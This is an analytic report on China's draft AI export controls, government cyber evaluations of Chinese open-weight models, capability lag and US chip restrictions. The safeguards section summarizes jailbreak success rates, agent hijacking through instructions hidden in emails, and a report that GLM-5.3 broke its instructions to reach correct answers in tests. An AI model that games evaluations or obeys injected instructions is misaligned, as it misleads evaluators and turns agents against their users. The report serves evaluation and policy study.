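Eleven days later, the company wants to publish the weights, as Moonshot did with K3. It now needs an export license, so it declares the release to MOFCOM, receives an automatic license and uploads the file. The weights are then public, and anyone may copy them to a foreign server without asking the ministry. The bank that would have needed a licensed installation a day earlier can now download the model.

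The rules would therefore add a declaration, and perhaps a short delay, to a release like Moonshot's in July. The most important change would be that MOFCOM would know about the release in advance. The ministry has not explained whether officials could refuse an automatic license or would review safety tests before granting one. If neither is the case, the license would be little more than a notification.

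Any export ban would override this procedure. If the company had trained the model on data that the state classifies as "core", it could not publish the weights. The company would need a new license for a later model with new weights, but the rules would still not cover Kimi K3, because its weights are already public.

MiniMax may be the first company affected by when the revised catalogue takes effect. If it publishes M4's weights before then, it has to register the export, which it may already have done. If it publishes them afterwards, it will need a license.

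The Chinese draft controls the publication of models, which would give MOFCOM a formal opportunity to stop a release, although it currently plans not to use it. No American agency has such an opportunity, and developers could have avoided the American rule of 2025 by publishing their models.

### The ban on malicious code

One of the 14 prohibited technologies uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code. Mutating code means rewriting it so that security software no longer recognizes it. The spokesperson said that people could use such technology to attack critical infrastructure, defense systems and core government systems, and that it could endanger both China's security and humanity's if "non-state actors or malicious entities" obtained it.

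This is a nonproliferation argument, much like the one American officials make about hacking abilities. Zhao Qiuyan, a researcher quoted by Global Times, called the listing of certain AI technologies a new measure against proliferation. But a criminal group is more likely to download a public model than to negotiate a technology transfer with a Chinese company. The ban would keep malicious code technology from non-state actors only if it also covered general models that can do the same job.

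CAICT's 2025 tests of Chinese coding models and the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro and M4 suggest that many general models can do what the ban covers. If MOFCOM interpreted the ban broadly, Chinese companies could not export any of their best models.

The ministry probably intends a narrower reading, in which the ban covers software or fine-tuned models built to produce malicious code, while a general model with the same ability goes through the near-automatic procedure. The ministry lists the largest general models separately, as restricted, which would serve little purpose if their ability to write malicious code already made most of them prohibited. It also proposes to restrict, not prohibit, AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities, a skill that usually comes with the ability to exploit them. The spokesperson described the scope as precise and limited, with most AI technology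 remaining free to export.

However, the published descriptions do not rule out the broad reading. In one answer, the spokesperson used a slightly different name for the technology, which refers to AI generating malicious code autonomously. A leading general model that can write, test and rewrite an attack without help fits that description well. Officials could use this ambiguity to stop a particularly dangerous release without changing the catalogue. Developers would be safer, and the ban would be more useful against proliferation, if MOFCOM set a test score or level of autonomy at which a general model falls under it.

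The draft would require a license to export vulnerability-discovery technology, which may help explain why MiniMax plans to offer some of M4's abilities only to Chinese research institutions. MiniMax may also simply be cautious.

### The ban on models trained on core data

The draft also prohibits the export of large models trained on China's "core data" and offered as a service. China's Data Security Law uses that term for data that bear on national security, the main sectors of the economy, people's basic welfare and major public interests. Training on "important data", a less sensitive category, would make a model of any size restricted, according to a post by Yuyuan Tantian, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (Stan, 2026) reported the post and also described a ban on agents built mainly for critical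 infrastructure, defense or core government work.

These rules protect the state's information. A language model can memorize parts of its training text, and a skilled user can sometimes get it to repeat them. If a ministry had a company train a model on secret records, publishing the weights would give foreign intelligence services unlimited attempts to extract those records. The ban would be justified even if the model were poor at hacking and useless for chemistry.

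The control would cover a general model only if its developer had access to core data, so it normally would not cover one trained on public web pages, books and computer code. A company that also works for the government might have to keep its government models strictly separate from its others, because the wording that Token Runner quotes sets no minimum amount of core data. Foreigners could not check compliance, since Chinese developers rarely publish their training data, but MOFCOM could ask to see it.

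Core-data models may also lose the exemption for online services. The spokesperson applied that exemption to companies offering "restricted" large models through an API, app or website, but did not mention prohibited models. The entry also refers to models offered as a service, so a company probably could not avoid the ban by keeping the weights in China and selling access abroad.

### From the July reports to the first registrations

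Chinese officials had begun closed-door talks about foreign access to the country's best models by June 2026, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. The Ministry of Commerce led the talks, and the state planning agency took part. In early July, Reuters reported that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss possible restrictions, which could have covered unreleased models. Officials at those meetings also raised the idea of making the leak or theft of AI technology an offense under the National Security Law.

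Later that month, the *Financial Times* reported that the ministry was consulting AI and semiconductor companies about controls on models, training data and chip designs, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026). The October draft kept all three subjects but dropped the idea of restricting foreigners' online access. The ministry says it took advice from the main companies before publishing the draft. Those companies had an obvious interest in keeping their foreign API customers, but nobody has published an account of how the proposal changed.

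Concern about American models also played a part. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, says Beijing was worried because Anthropic's Mythos had shown how much AI could help attackers. It also says that in September China and the United States set up a dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents involving advanced AI. The MOFCOM spokesperson said in October that China wanted to work with other countries on the risks of AI proliferation and loss of control.

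On October 22, six days after the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian posted that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". MiniMax confirmed its registration to the stock exchange the next day. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters, so the post is the only evidence of its registration and licensing rights.

The announcement only requires companies to supply information before they export. Nothing in its text requires them to wait for approval, although the post describes registration as if it were permission. Officials may still treat the procedure as an informal approval, since few Chinese companies would go ahead if the ministry objected. Either way, registration was not a major obstacle, since two companies completed it within a week.

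Since October 16, Chinese companies have had to register models above the draft's size threshold before publishing them. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, and the model is above that threshold, so Moonshot had to register it first. Publishing a model this large without registering it breaks a Chinese rule but no American one.

China does not appear to have published the final catalogue yet. Token Runner found no final version on MOFCOM's website on October 28, and on November 2 China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as proposed. The public could comment until November 15. There are no known reports of a final version from the following three weeks, but its absence has not been confirmed.

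An earlier revision of the catalogue took about a year. MOFCOM published a draft in late 2022 and the final version on December 21, 2023, which took effect the same day. *因时而变* (段, 鲁 and colleagues, 2024) describes how the ministry dropped some entries in the meantime and, after comments from industry, narrowed several new ones on advanced technology. The final version had 134 entries, down from 164 in the catalogue it replaced. If the ministry works at the same pace this time, the registration duty could last until late 2027, and the model thresholds could change before they take effect.

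### Whether Beijing has settled on tiered control

Two months before the draft appeared, Cheung and Wang (2026) argued in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that the Chinese government was moving toward graded controls. Companies would publish basic models freely, submit the most advanced ones for security review, and keep the most sensitive ones inside China.

At a discussion that China's Supreme People's Court held in May, Chen Bing, a scholar at Nankai University, proposed regulating open-source technology in tiers. General-purpose technology would require a simple filing, frontier technology would face export controls with a security assessment, and core technology that affects national security would in principle stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, wanted to bar publication of any model that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find weaknesses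 in computer systems. By late July, Yuyuan Tantian was explaining the idea of tiers to a general audience.

Cheung and Wang conceded that this was still a discussion among scholars and in official media. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) thought it was too early to identify a policy. President Xi's July speech had encouraged open source but also demanded security and control, which Webster interpreted as an unresolved tension. He pointed out that the phrase about openness dates from 2017, before large language models existed, so repeating it did not prove a new commitment to publishing weights.

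Webster also asked why Beijing had allowed DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. The government could have stopped any of them, with or without a specific law, so officials evidently considered the risk acceptable. Webster doubted that fear of dissidents would change their minds, because identity checks and surveillance already make it hard to reach large numbers of Chinese people undetected. He thought cyberattacks on Chinese interests were more likely to do so. Mark Witzke, who studies technology policy at the University of California San Diego, made a prediction similar to Shen's. He said that as open models approach the abilities of Mythos, China may decide, as the United States did, that they are too dangerous to release.

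An engineer at Z.ai gave Cheung and Wang one reason why officials are not worried. The engineer said that few actors have enough computing power to run the largest models at a threatening scale, and that the United States, which has enough, already has better models. This argument applies to foreign governments but much less to criminal groups, which can afford to rent a server that runs Kimi K3. It therefore holds only for attackers who need to run many copies at once.

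Cheung and Wang also explain why Beijing values open weights for its own use. With the weights, the Chinese government, banks and military can run a model offline and train it on classified data, without depending on a provider that could cut them off. Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to a model they can examine. But developers could meet both needs by sharing the weights of their top models only inside China. Beijing needs worldwide publication for its influence abroad and for its companies' reputation.

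The October draft settles part of the disagreement, since MOFCOM has adopted tiers. Most AI technology is free to export, the largest models are restricted, and a few kinds are prohibited. Global Times quoted a researcher who described the system as tiered management. The Cyberspace Administration's standards committee, TC260, is also working on grades. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published in September, has an appendix of principles for grading AI risks, though the framework is guidance and does not license exports.

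The middle tier, however, does little to restrict open weights. Chen wanted a security assessment for frontier models, but MOFCOM proposes an automatic license. The proposal's top tier depends mostly on secret data and intended use, so it leaves out Huang's category of general models with dangerous abilities. Cheung and Wang were right about the structure, but Webster's main point still holds, because the ministries have not decided how dangerous a general model must be before they stop its publication. They could settle that later by withdrawing the automatic license for models above a certain level, without building a new system.

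## What tests show about capability, safeguards and the gap to closed models

To set a limit on how dangerous a published model may be, Chinese officials would need to know what a model can do, whether its safeguards hold, and how much its release adds to what people can already download. Most public evidence on these questions comes from two government testing bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American center CAISI. Most of that evidence concerns hacking.

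### The joint study of Kimi K3

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the two bodies' joint test of the model and came out on July 23, four days before the weights became available.

ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, tested whether the model could turn a known software flaw into an exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of the flaw. The benchmark contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and can earn credit for 16 achievements. These range from reaching the faulty code to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

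Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of hacking ability, compared with 24% for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model in this area. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 earned credit only for partial progress and never achieved arbitrary code execution, which the best American models achieved on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

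The size of the gap depends on which American models K3 is compared with. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated two weeks earlier, reports scores on the same benchmark of 38.1% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. K3 was therefore only six to nine points behind Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which were already publicly available, but 44 points behind the group in the joint study. The two evaluations probably used slightly different settings, since GLM-5.2 got a different score, 21.4%, in the earlier one.

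The testers also had K3 attack a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which has about 20 machines on four subnets. A full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to TechInformed, the steps run from scouting the network, through stealing credentials and moving between machines, to copying out data, and the later ones require more specialist knowledge. With a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models reached 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models had finished it in six and seven.

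UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself, once someone directed it to and gave it initial access. They did not extend this conclusion to well-defended networks. The simulation had no human defenders or security software, its designers had built in a path to the end, and actions that would normally set off an alarm carried no penalty.

Ten attempts are also a small sample, so one success is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. Even a low rate could be useful to an attacker with many possible targets. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, 22 attempts would give about a 90% chance of at least one success. On a real network, though, the failures might alert the defenders.

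K3's overall cyber rating has a wide confidence interval because it rests on ExploitBench alone. The testers ran only a selection of their usual tests because of how K3 was hosted at the time. They also switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, such as filters, to measure those models' full ability. That is the right way to compare skill, but it overstates what the public can get from an American service. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations. Someone blocked by Anthropic's or OpenAI's filters might therefore get more help from K3 than from a more skilled American model.

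### Results since July

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. The company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). MiniMax also cited safety when it delayed the release of M4 almost four months later.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI tested GLM-5.3 in September and found it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, also ran their own tests, which showed that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without human help. Anthropic had announced that ability in Mythos Preview five months earlier.

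Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its findings need outside support. The research organization Epoch AI supplied some in October. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six recent releases of the Firefox browser, using about $1,000 of computing per attack. The model worked from fixes that Firefox's developer, Mozilla, had published but not yet delivered to users. This is stronger evidence of practical danger than a score on a test using old flaws, because people were still using the vulnerable software.

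Some of GLM-5.3's test results may overstate its skill. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on tests by the security company Irregular. The model completed some multistage attacks, but in separate evaluations it broke its instructions to reach correct answers. An evaluator who checks only the answers would count those as successes. Cheating is harder when a test requires a working exploit against a real browser.

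UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8, reports the newest result: Kimi K3.1 Pro is the first open-weight model to match Anthropic's Mythos 5 from June on three new simulated networks. These networks address some of the criticism of The Last Ones because they include real-time antivirus software, signed network traffic and patched machines. K3.1 Pro still got around these defenses in some runs, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

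On one of the networks, K3.1 Pro finished the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. The difference could easily be chance, so the models look about equal. Neither finished the attack on the hardest network. K3.1 Pro reached this level even though Moonshot had removed hacking material from its training data.

### How well the safeguards hold

In September 2025, CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1-0528 with openly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak, a prompt meant to get around a model's refusals. R1-0528 complied with 94% of the requests, while the American comparison models complied with 8%. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models in that study.

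By mid-2026, refusals had improved in at least one Chinese model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests CAISI gave it, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. When the jailbreaks did get an answer, it often contained less useful detail than in the earlier test. That test used a different set of requests, so the results cannot be compared exactly. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* described a similar trend across leading models in May 2026, with safeguards against misuse improving while safety against loss of control stagnated.

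GLM-5.2 behaved very differently when the request did not sound malicious. CAISI gave it ten exploit-writing tasks from ExploitBench, each lasting up to 300 messages, and it never refused. The nonprofit SaferAI also saw no refusals on offensive hacking or on biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test.

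These findings about GLM-5.2 are compatible because the model had learned to refuse requests that stated a criminal purpose but treated exploit writing as ordinary technical work. Security professionals write exploits to test their own systems, so a model that always refused such requests would be less useful to them, but an attacker can get the same help by leaving out the purpose.

Z.ai spent two weeks strengthening GLM-5.3, but this did not give it strong protection. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place. A rival company chose those techniques, so the exact percentages warrant some caution. UK AISI got similar results with other Chinese models. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a few hacking tasks, mostly in reverse engineering, but its refusals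 barely slowed the testers. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, even without a jailbreak.

All these figures are lower limits on how easily someone could misuse the published weights, because CAISI left the trained refusals in place and a downloader can cheaply remove them. Refusal rates are a better guide to misuse by casual users and people who use the model through somebody else's servers.

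Concordia AI assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro with extra safeguards, as a careful company would run it, and without them, which is closer to what a downloader gets. The reassuring result applies to both versions because it was based on the model's limited abilities.

Some closed models also have weak safeguards. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of harmful request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. xAI and Google can at least repair these hosted models after such a finding.

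Open-weight models can also endanger the people who use them. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email or document to turn the AI agent that reads it against its user. CAISI found in 2025 that agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on American models. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away passwords. GLM-5.2 did much better, with none of 31 public attacks hijacking it. It also withstood more rounds of tailored attacks than other open-weight models did, though fewer than the American models.

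### Biology and chemistry

Evidence about biological and chemical weapons is much more limited. UK AISI warns against extending its cyber results to other abilities, and the biology tests of Chinese models mostly measure whether the models answer or refuse.

CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions. The model answered more often, and in more detail, than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI graded compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a detailed but wrong answer counted against a model as much as a correct one. These results show a weakness in GLM-5.2's refusals, but not how much it would help someone make a pathogen.

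SaferAI's capability tests placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in both biology and hacking. GLM-5.2 was also fairly close to closed models on FrontierScience, a more general test of olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology. It scored 74.5%, compared with 79% for GPT-5.5 and 83% for Mythos Preview. These gaps are far smaller than those on ExploitBench, but solving olympiad problems is very different from practical weapons work.

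At the end of 2025, UK AISI reported that leading models outperformed PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. If open-weight models trail them by less than a year in these skills too, some would have reached the same level by the end of 2026. This is an extrapolation, because evaluators have measured the lag mainly for hacking and general ability.

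Concordia AI tracks the trend within China. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes its monitoring platform, which began in 2025 with 15 developers from several countries and measures biological and chemical risks separately. In August 2026, Concordia AI announced that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

### How evaluators measure capability lag

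Capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. To measure it, an evaluator tests an open-weight model, finds the first closed model that did about as well on the same test, and calculates the time between their release dates.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports how GLM-5.2 performed on 70 short hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty, from novice to expert. The model had five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At every level, its success rate was comparable to those of Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which both came out in February 2026. GLM-5.2 came out in June, so it lagged them by four months.

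On the long attack in The Last Ones, a simulated network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in November 2025. That made the lag almost seven months. UK AISI's widely quoted estimate of "4 to 7 months" therefore combines two lags, four months on short tasks and seven on long ones, and is not a margin of error around one number. UK AISI puts less weight on the longer figure because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. A model can also stall in a network because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan, and the number of steps completed doesn't show which.

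CAISI combines many tests into one scale, using a method from educational testing called item response theory. The method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then rescales the abilities so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. In its spring 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI scored that model at 800, Opus 4.6 at 999 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

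CAISI converts points into months by finding when American models reached V4 Pro's level. The match was OpenAI's GPT-5, released about eight months before V4 Pro. Since then, the American frontier had gained roughly 460 points, or nearly 60 a month. V4 Pro's score had a margin of error of 28 points, or about two weeks at that rate. The choice of tests affects the estimate far more. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected, V4 Pro matched models released about two months earlier.

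CAISI has a stake in these comparisons. Its mandate includes assessing "adversary AI systems", and in 2025 the Commerce Secretary used CAISI's DeepSeek study to declare that American AI dominates. But CAISI committed to its tests before seeing V4 Pro's results, whereas DeepSeek could choose which scores to report. CAISI and UK AISI also used different hacking tasks for GLM-5.2 and both found it similar to Opus 4.6, so at least that estimate does not depend on one government's choices.

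### Current estimates

UK AISI measured that open-weight models released from January to September 2025 trailed closed models in cyber capability by six to ten months. Its estimate for 2026 was clearly narrower, at four to seven months. In December it judged that the gap had "broadly held" since July. The table compares its figures with the others.

| Evaluator | Open-weight model | What the tests covered | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
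|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, including hacking | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks; long attacks | Opus 4.6; Opus 4.5 | 4 months; almost 7 months |
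| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Combined hacking index | Leading closed models | 6 to 7 months |
| UK AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Long attacks on defended networks | Mythos 5 | 4 months to launch, 5 to weights |

Epoch AI puts open-weight models 6-7 months behind closed ones on cyber capabilities (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). For AI in general, the *International AI Safety Report* (Clare and Prunkl, 2026) puts the gap at less than a year.

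Part of the disagreement comes from the dates used. An open-weight model's lag is shortest on the day it is released and grows daily until a better open-weight model comes out. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short hacking tasks in June and five months behind by mid-July, when Moonshot launched K3. In the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) compare "today's" best open-weight model with closed models from six to seven months before. If they were counting back from October, GLM-5.3's lag at its release in August would have been only four or five months, which is close to UK AISI's results.

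The starting date is also uncertain, because Mythos 5 may not have been the first closed model able to handle UK AISI's new networks. If Mythos Preview could have done as well in April, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag would be six months to its launch and seven to the release of its weights. Companies also have models for some time before they release them. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI in software vulnerability research, measures the lag from the first system of any kind to reach a given level, including private ones. By that measure, open-weight models took up to 10 months to match the first systems capable of finding and confirming flaws, and up to 14 months to match the first that could do so at an expert standard. These figures are upper limits, because an earlier open-weight model may have had the ability but not been documented. The same review puts the lag on benchmarks at about eight months.

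None of these estimates measures how soon a particular attacker will have the ability. *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a July 2026 paper that models the effects of open release, distinguishes between the lag between release dates, the time someone needs to find a substitute, and the time needed to turn a capability into a real attack or defense. A criminal group might take months to set up a large new model, or it might already be getting into a closed one with stolen accounts.

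Price can shorten or lengthen that time. UK AISI estimated that one full-length run of The Last Ones cost $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. The price of one Opus run would therefore cover about 70 runs with V4 Pro, but the extra attempts would help only with tasks that V4 Pro sometimes solves. On that network, V4 Pro did not get as far as Sonnet 4.5, a closed model from seven months earlier that was not Anthropic's best.

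### Why the lag depends on the test

CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro vary greatly from one kind of task to another.

| Benchmark | What it tests | V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Advanced high-school mathematics | 97% | 100% | 3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 90% | 96% | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported software faults | 74% | 81% | 7 |
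| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 79% | 33 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 78% | 34 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Difficult hacking puzzles | 32% | 71% | 39 |

The small gaps are partly an effect of easy tests. Once every good model scores above 90% in mathematics, the test can no longer separate them, and an open-weight model appears to have caught up. Hacking puzzles still leave most models plenty of room to fail. (CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score on them from a subset of the puzzles.)

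The gap also looks smaller on public benchmarks such as GPQA and SWE-Bench Verified, possibly because their questions or close copies entered the training data. Developers are very unlikely to have trained on PortBench, which is private, or on the ARC-AGI-2 questions CAISI used, which only a few outsiders may have seen. The results for GLM-5.2 fit this pattern, as Z.ai placed its coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, while CAISI found it well below even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

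A small gap between models on short tasks can also become a large one on long attacks, because differences in reliability compound with each step. Suppose that all 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally hard and that one failure ended the attack. A model that succeeded at 93% of steps would finish about one attempt in ten, like Kimi K3, while one that succeeded at 98% or 99% would finish more than half, roughly like the best American models. The two would look almost the same on single tasks. This is only a rough picture, because real steps vary in difficulty and a model can often try again.

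Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark suggests a deeper cause in his newsletter, Import AI (2026). He thinks open-weight models can look strong on the surface but sometimes lack closed models' ability to apply what they know to unfamiliar situations. The test results fit this idea and the simpler explanation about reliability equally well.

A model's capabilities also depend on what its developer chooses to train. Moonshot's models have repeatedly done better at knowledge and mathematics than at hacking. In November 2025, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking outscored GPT-5 on one mathematics test, 93.1% to 91.8%, but solved only 40% of the hacking problems in the Cybench benchmark, against GPT-5's 73.5%. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3's weakness at hacking could come from distillation, if Moonshot trained it on answers from Claude, whose filters block advanced hacking questions.

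Open-weight models do not always lag more in hacking than in overall ability. CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was six months behind overall but only four months behind in hacking. It considered GLM-5.2 probably the strongest open-weight model for programming, a skill that helps in finding and exploiting software flaws. Moonshot has since closed much of its own gap in hacking. In July, its K3 model completed an attack on an undefended network in one of ten attempts. K3.1 Pro, launched three months later, performed about as well as Mythos 5 on defended networks.

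## Western limits on chips and model access, and distillation

Chinese open-weight models have stayed within months of the American frontier even though Western governments and companies try to restrict their developers' access to advanced chips and the strongest closed models. Export controls limit the supply of chips, which a company needs both to train a model and to serve it to customers. Terms of service and regional blocks are meant to keep Chinese developers away from the closed models, whose answers make good training material. There is considerable evidence that Chinese companies have got around the chip controls, but the evidence that they have got around the restrictions on closed models comes mostly from their accusers.

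### The chip rules in late 2026

Since October 2022, exporters have needed a US license to send the most powerful AI chips to China, and the Commerce Department has changed the limits several times. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on the H800, a chip Nvidia designed for China to comply with the first limits, as Jin and colleagues note. The department extended the limits to the H800 in October 2023. In January 2026 it relaxed its policy slightly by agreeing to consider sales of the H200, an older chip, case by case. The ban on selling Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, including the B300 and GB300, remained, and the government reaffirmed it in a memo in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026).

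These rules dealt with where the hardware went. They did not clearly cover a Chinese company that paid a data center in Malaysia or Thailand to train a model on chips that never entered China. An American agency began mapping such rentals in August 2026. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes them as legal. This review led to the interim rule that took effect on November 19, which also repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to avoid the limits on shipments.

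According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary of the rule, an exporter needs a license if it knows its chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score on this measure is roughly its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 16,000, and the threshold equals about 750 H100s.

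Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 on 32 H100s, about 4% of the threshold. The rule therefore restricts renting enough chips to train a large model much more than renting enough to run a finished one. Operators can't avoid it by dividing the work between sites, because data centers that share resources over a network count as one. Operators already above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license.

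The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick judged that these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk" of chips being diverted, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Companies with American headquarters can receive chips there without this license if the exporter reports the transaction.

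### Smuggled and rented chips

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, gives the largest published estimate of smuggling. It estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China. If each chip draws about two kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is roughly 750,000 chips. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Because that share includes lawful rentals, it measures how far the controls have fallen short of their aim rather than how often companies have broken them.

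Both estimates depend on indirect evidence, but there is now little doubt that smuggling occurs. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, insisted for years that there was no evidence of it. At a Senate hearing on December 3, he testified that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, PBS News reported.

Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean company with deep ties to China, spent at least $4.6 billion on Nvidia servers and rented them to Chinese customers, including Alibaba, according to Grunewald. Such rentals can be lawful, but Megaspeed is also suspected of smuggling chips into China. An exporter that sells to such a company may have trouble telling whether a given server will be rented out or smuggled.

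Chip prices suggest that the controls still have an effect. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported a black-market price of $2.8 million for B300 systems in November. By then Nvidia was also requiring its cloud partners abroad to do at least 51% of their business with non-Chinese customers. Chinese developers can still get restricted chips, but they pay far more than their American competitors and cannot count on further deliveries.

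### The allegations about Moonshot's chips

On July 22, 2026, six days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the company of obtaining restricted chips. He wrote on social media that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 chips and that it "has accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models" (quoted by Stan, 2026, in *White House*). Moonshot and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Li (2026), in *Kimi K3 under fire, Part 1*, reported that the US government was investigating.

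Kratsios's two claims have different legal weight. Blackwell chips were off limits to Chinese companies, so somebody probably broke American law if Moonshot bought the servers without a license. The case is less clear if Moonshot only rented chips in Thailand. The November rule was meant to stop such rentals. BIS asserts in the rule that some earlier rentals were already unlawful, but Morrison Foerster calls its assertions contestable. Kratsios also wrote only that Moonshot "likely" used the chips for K3.

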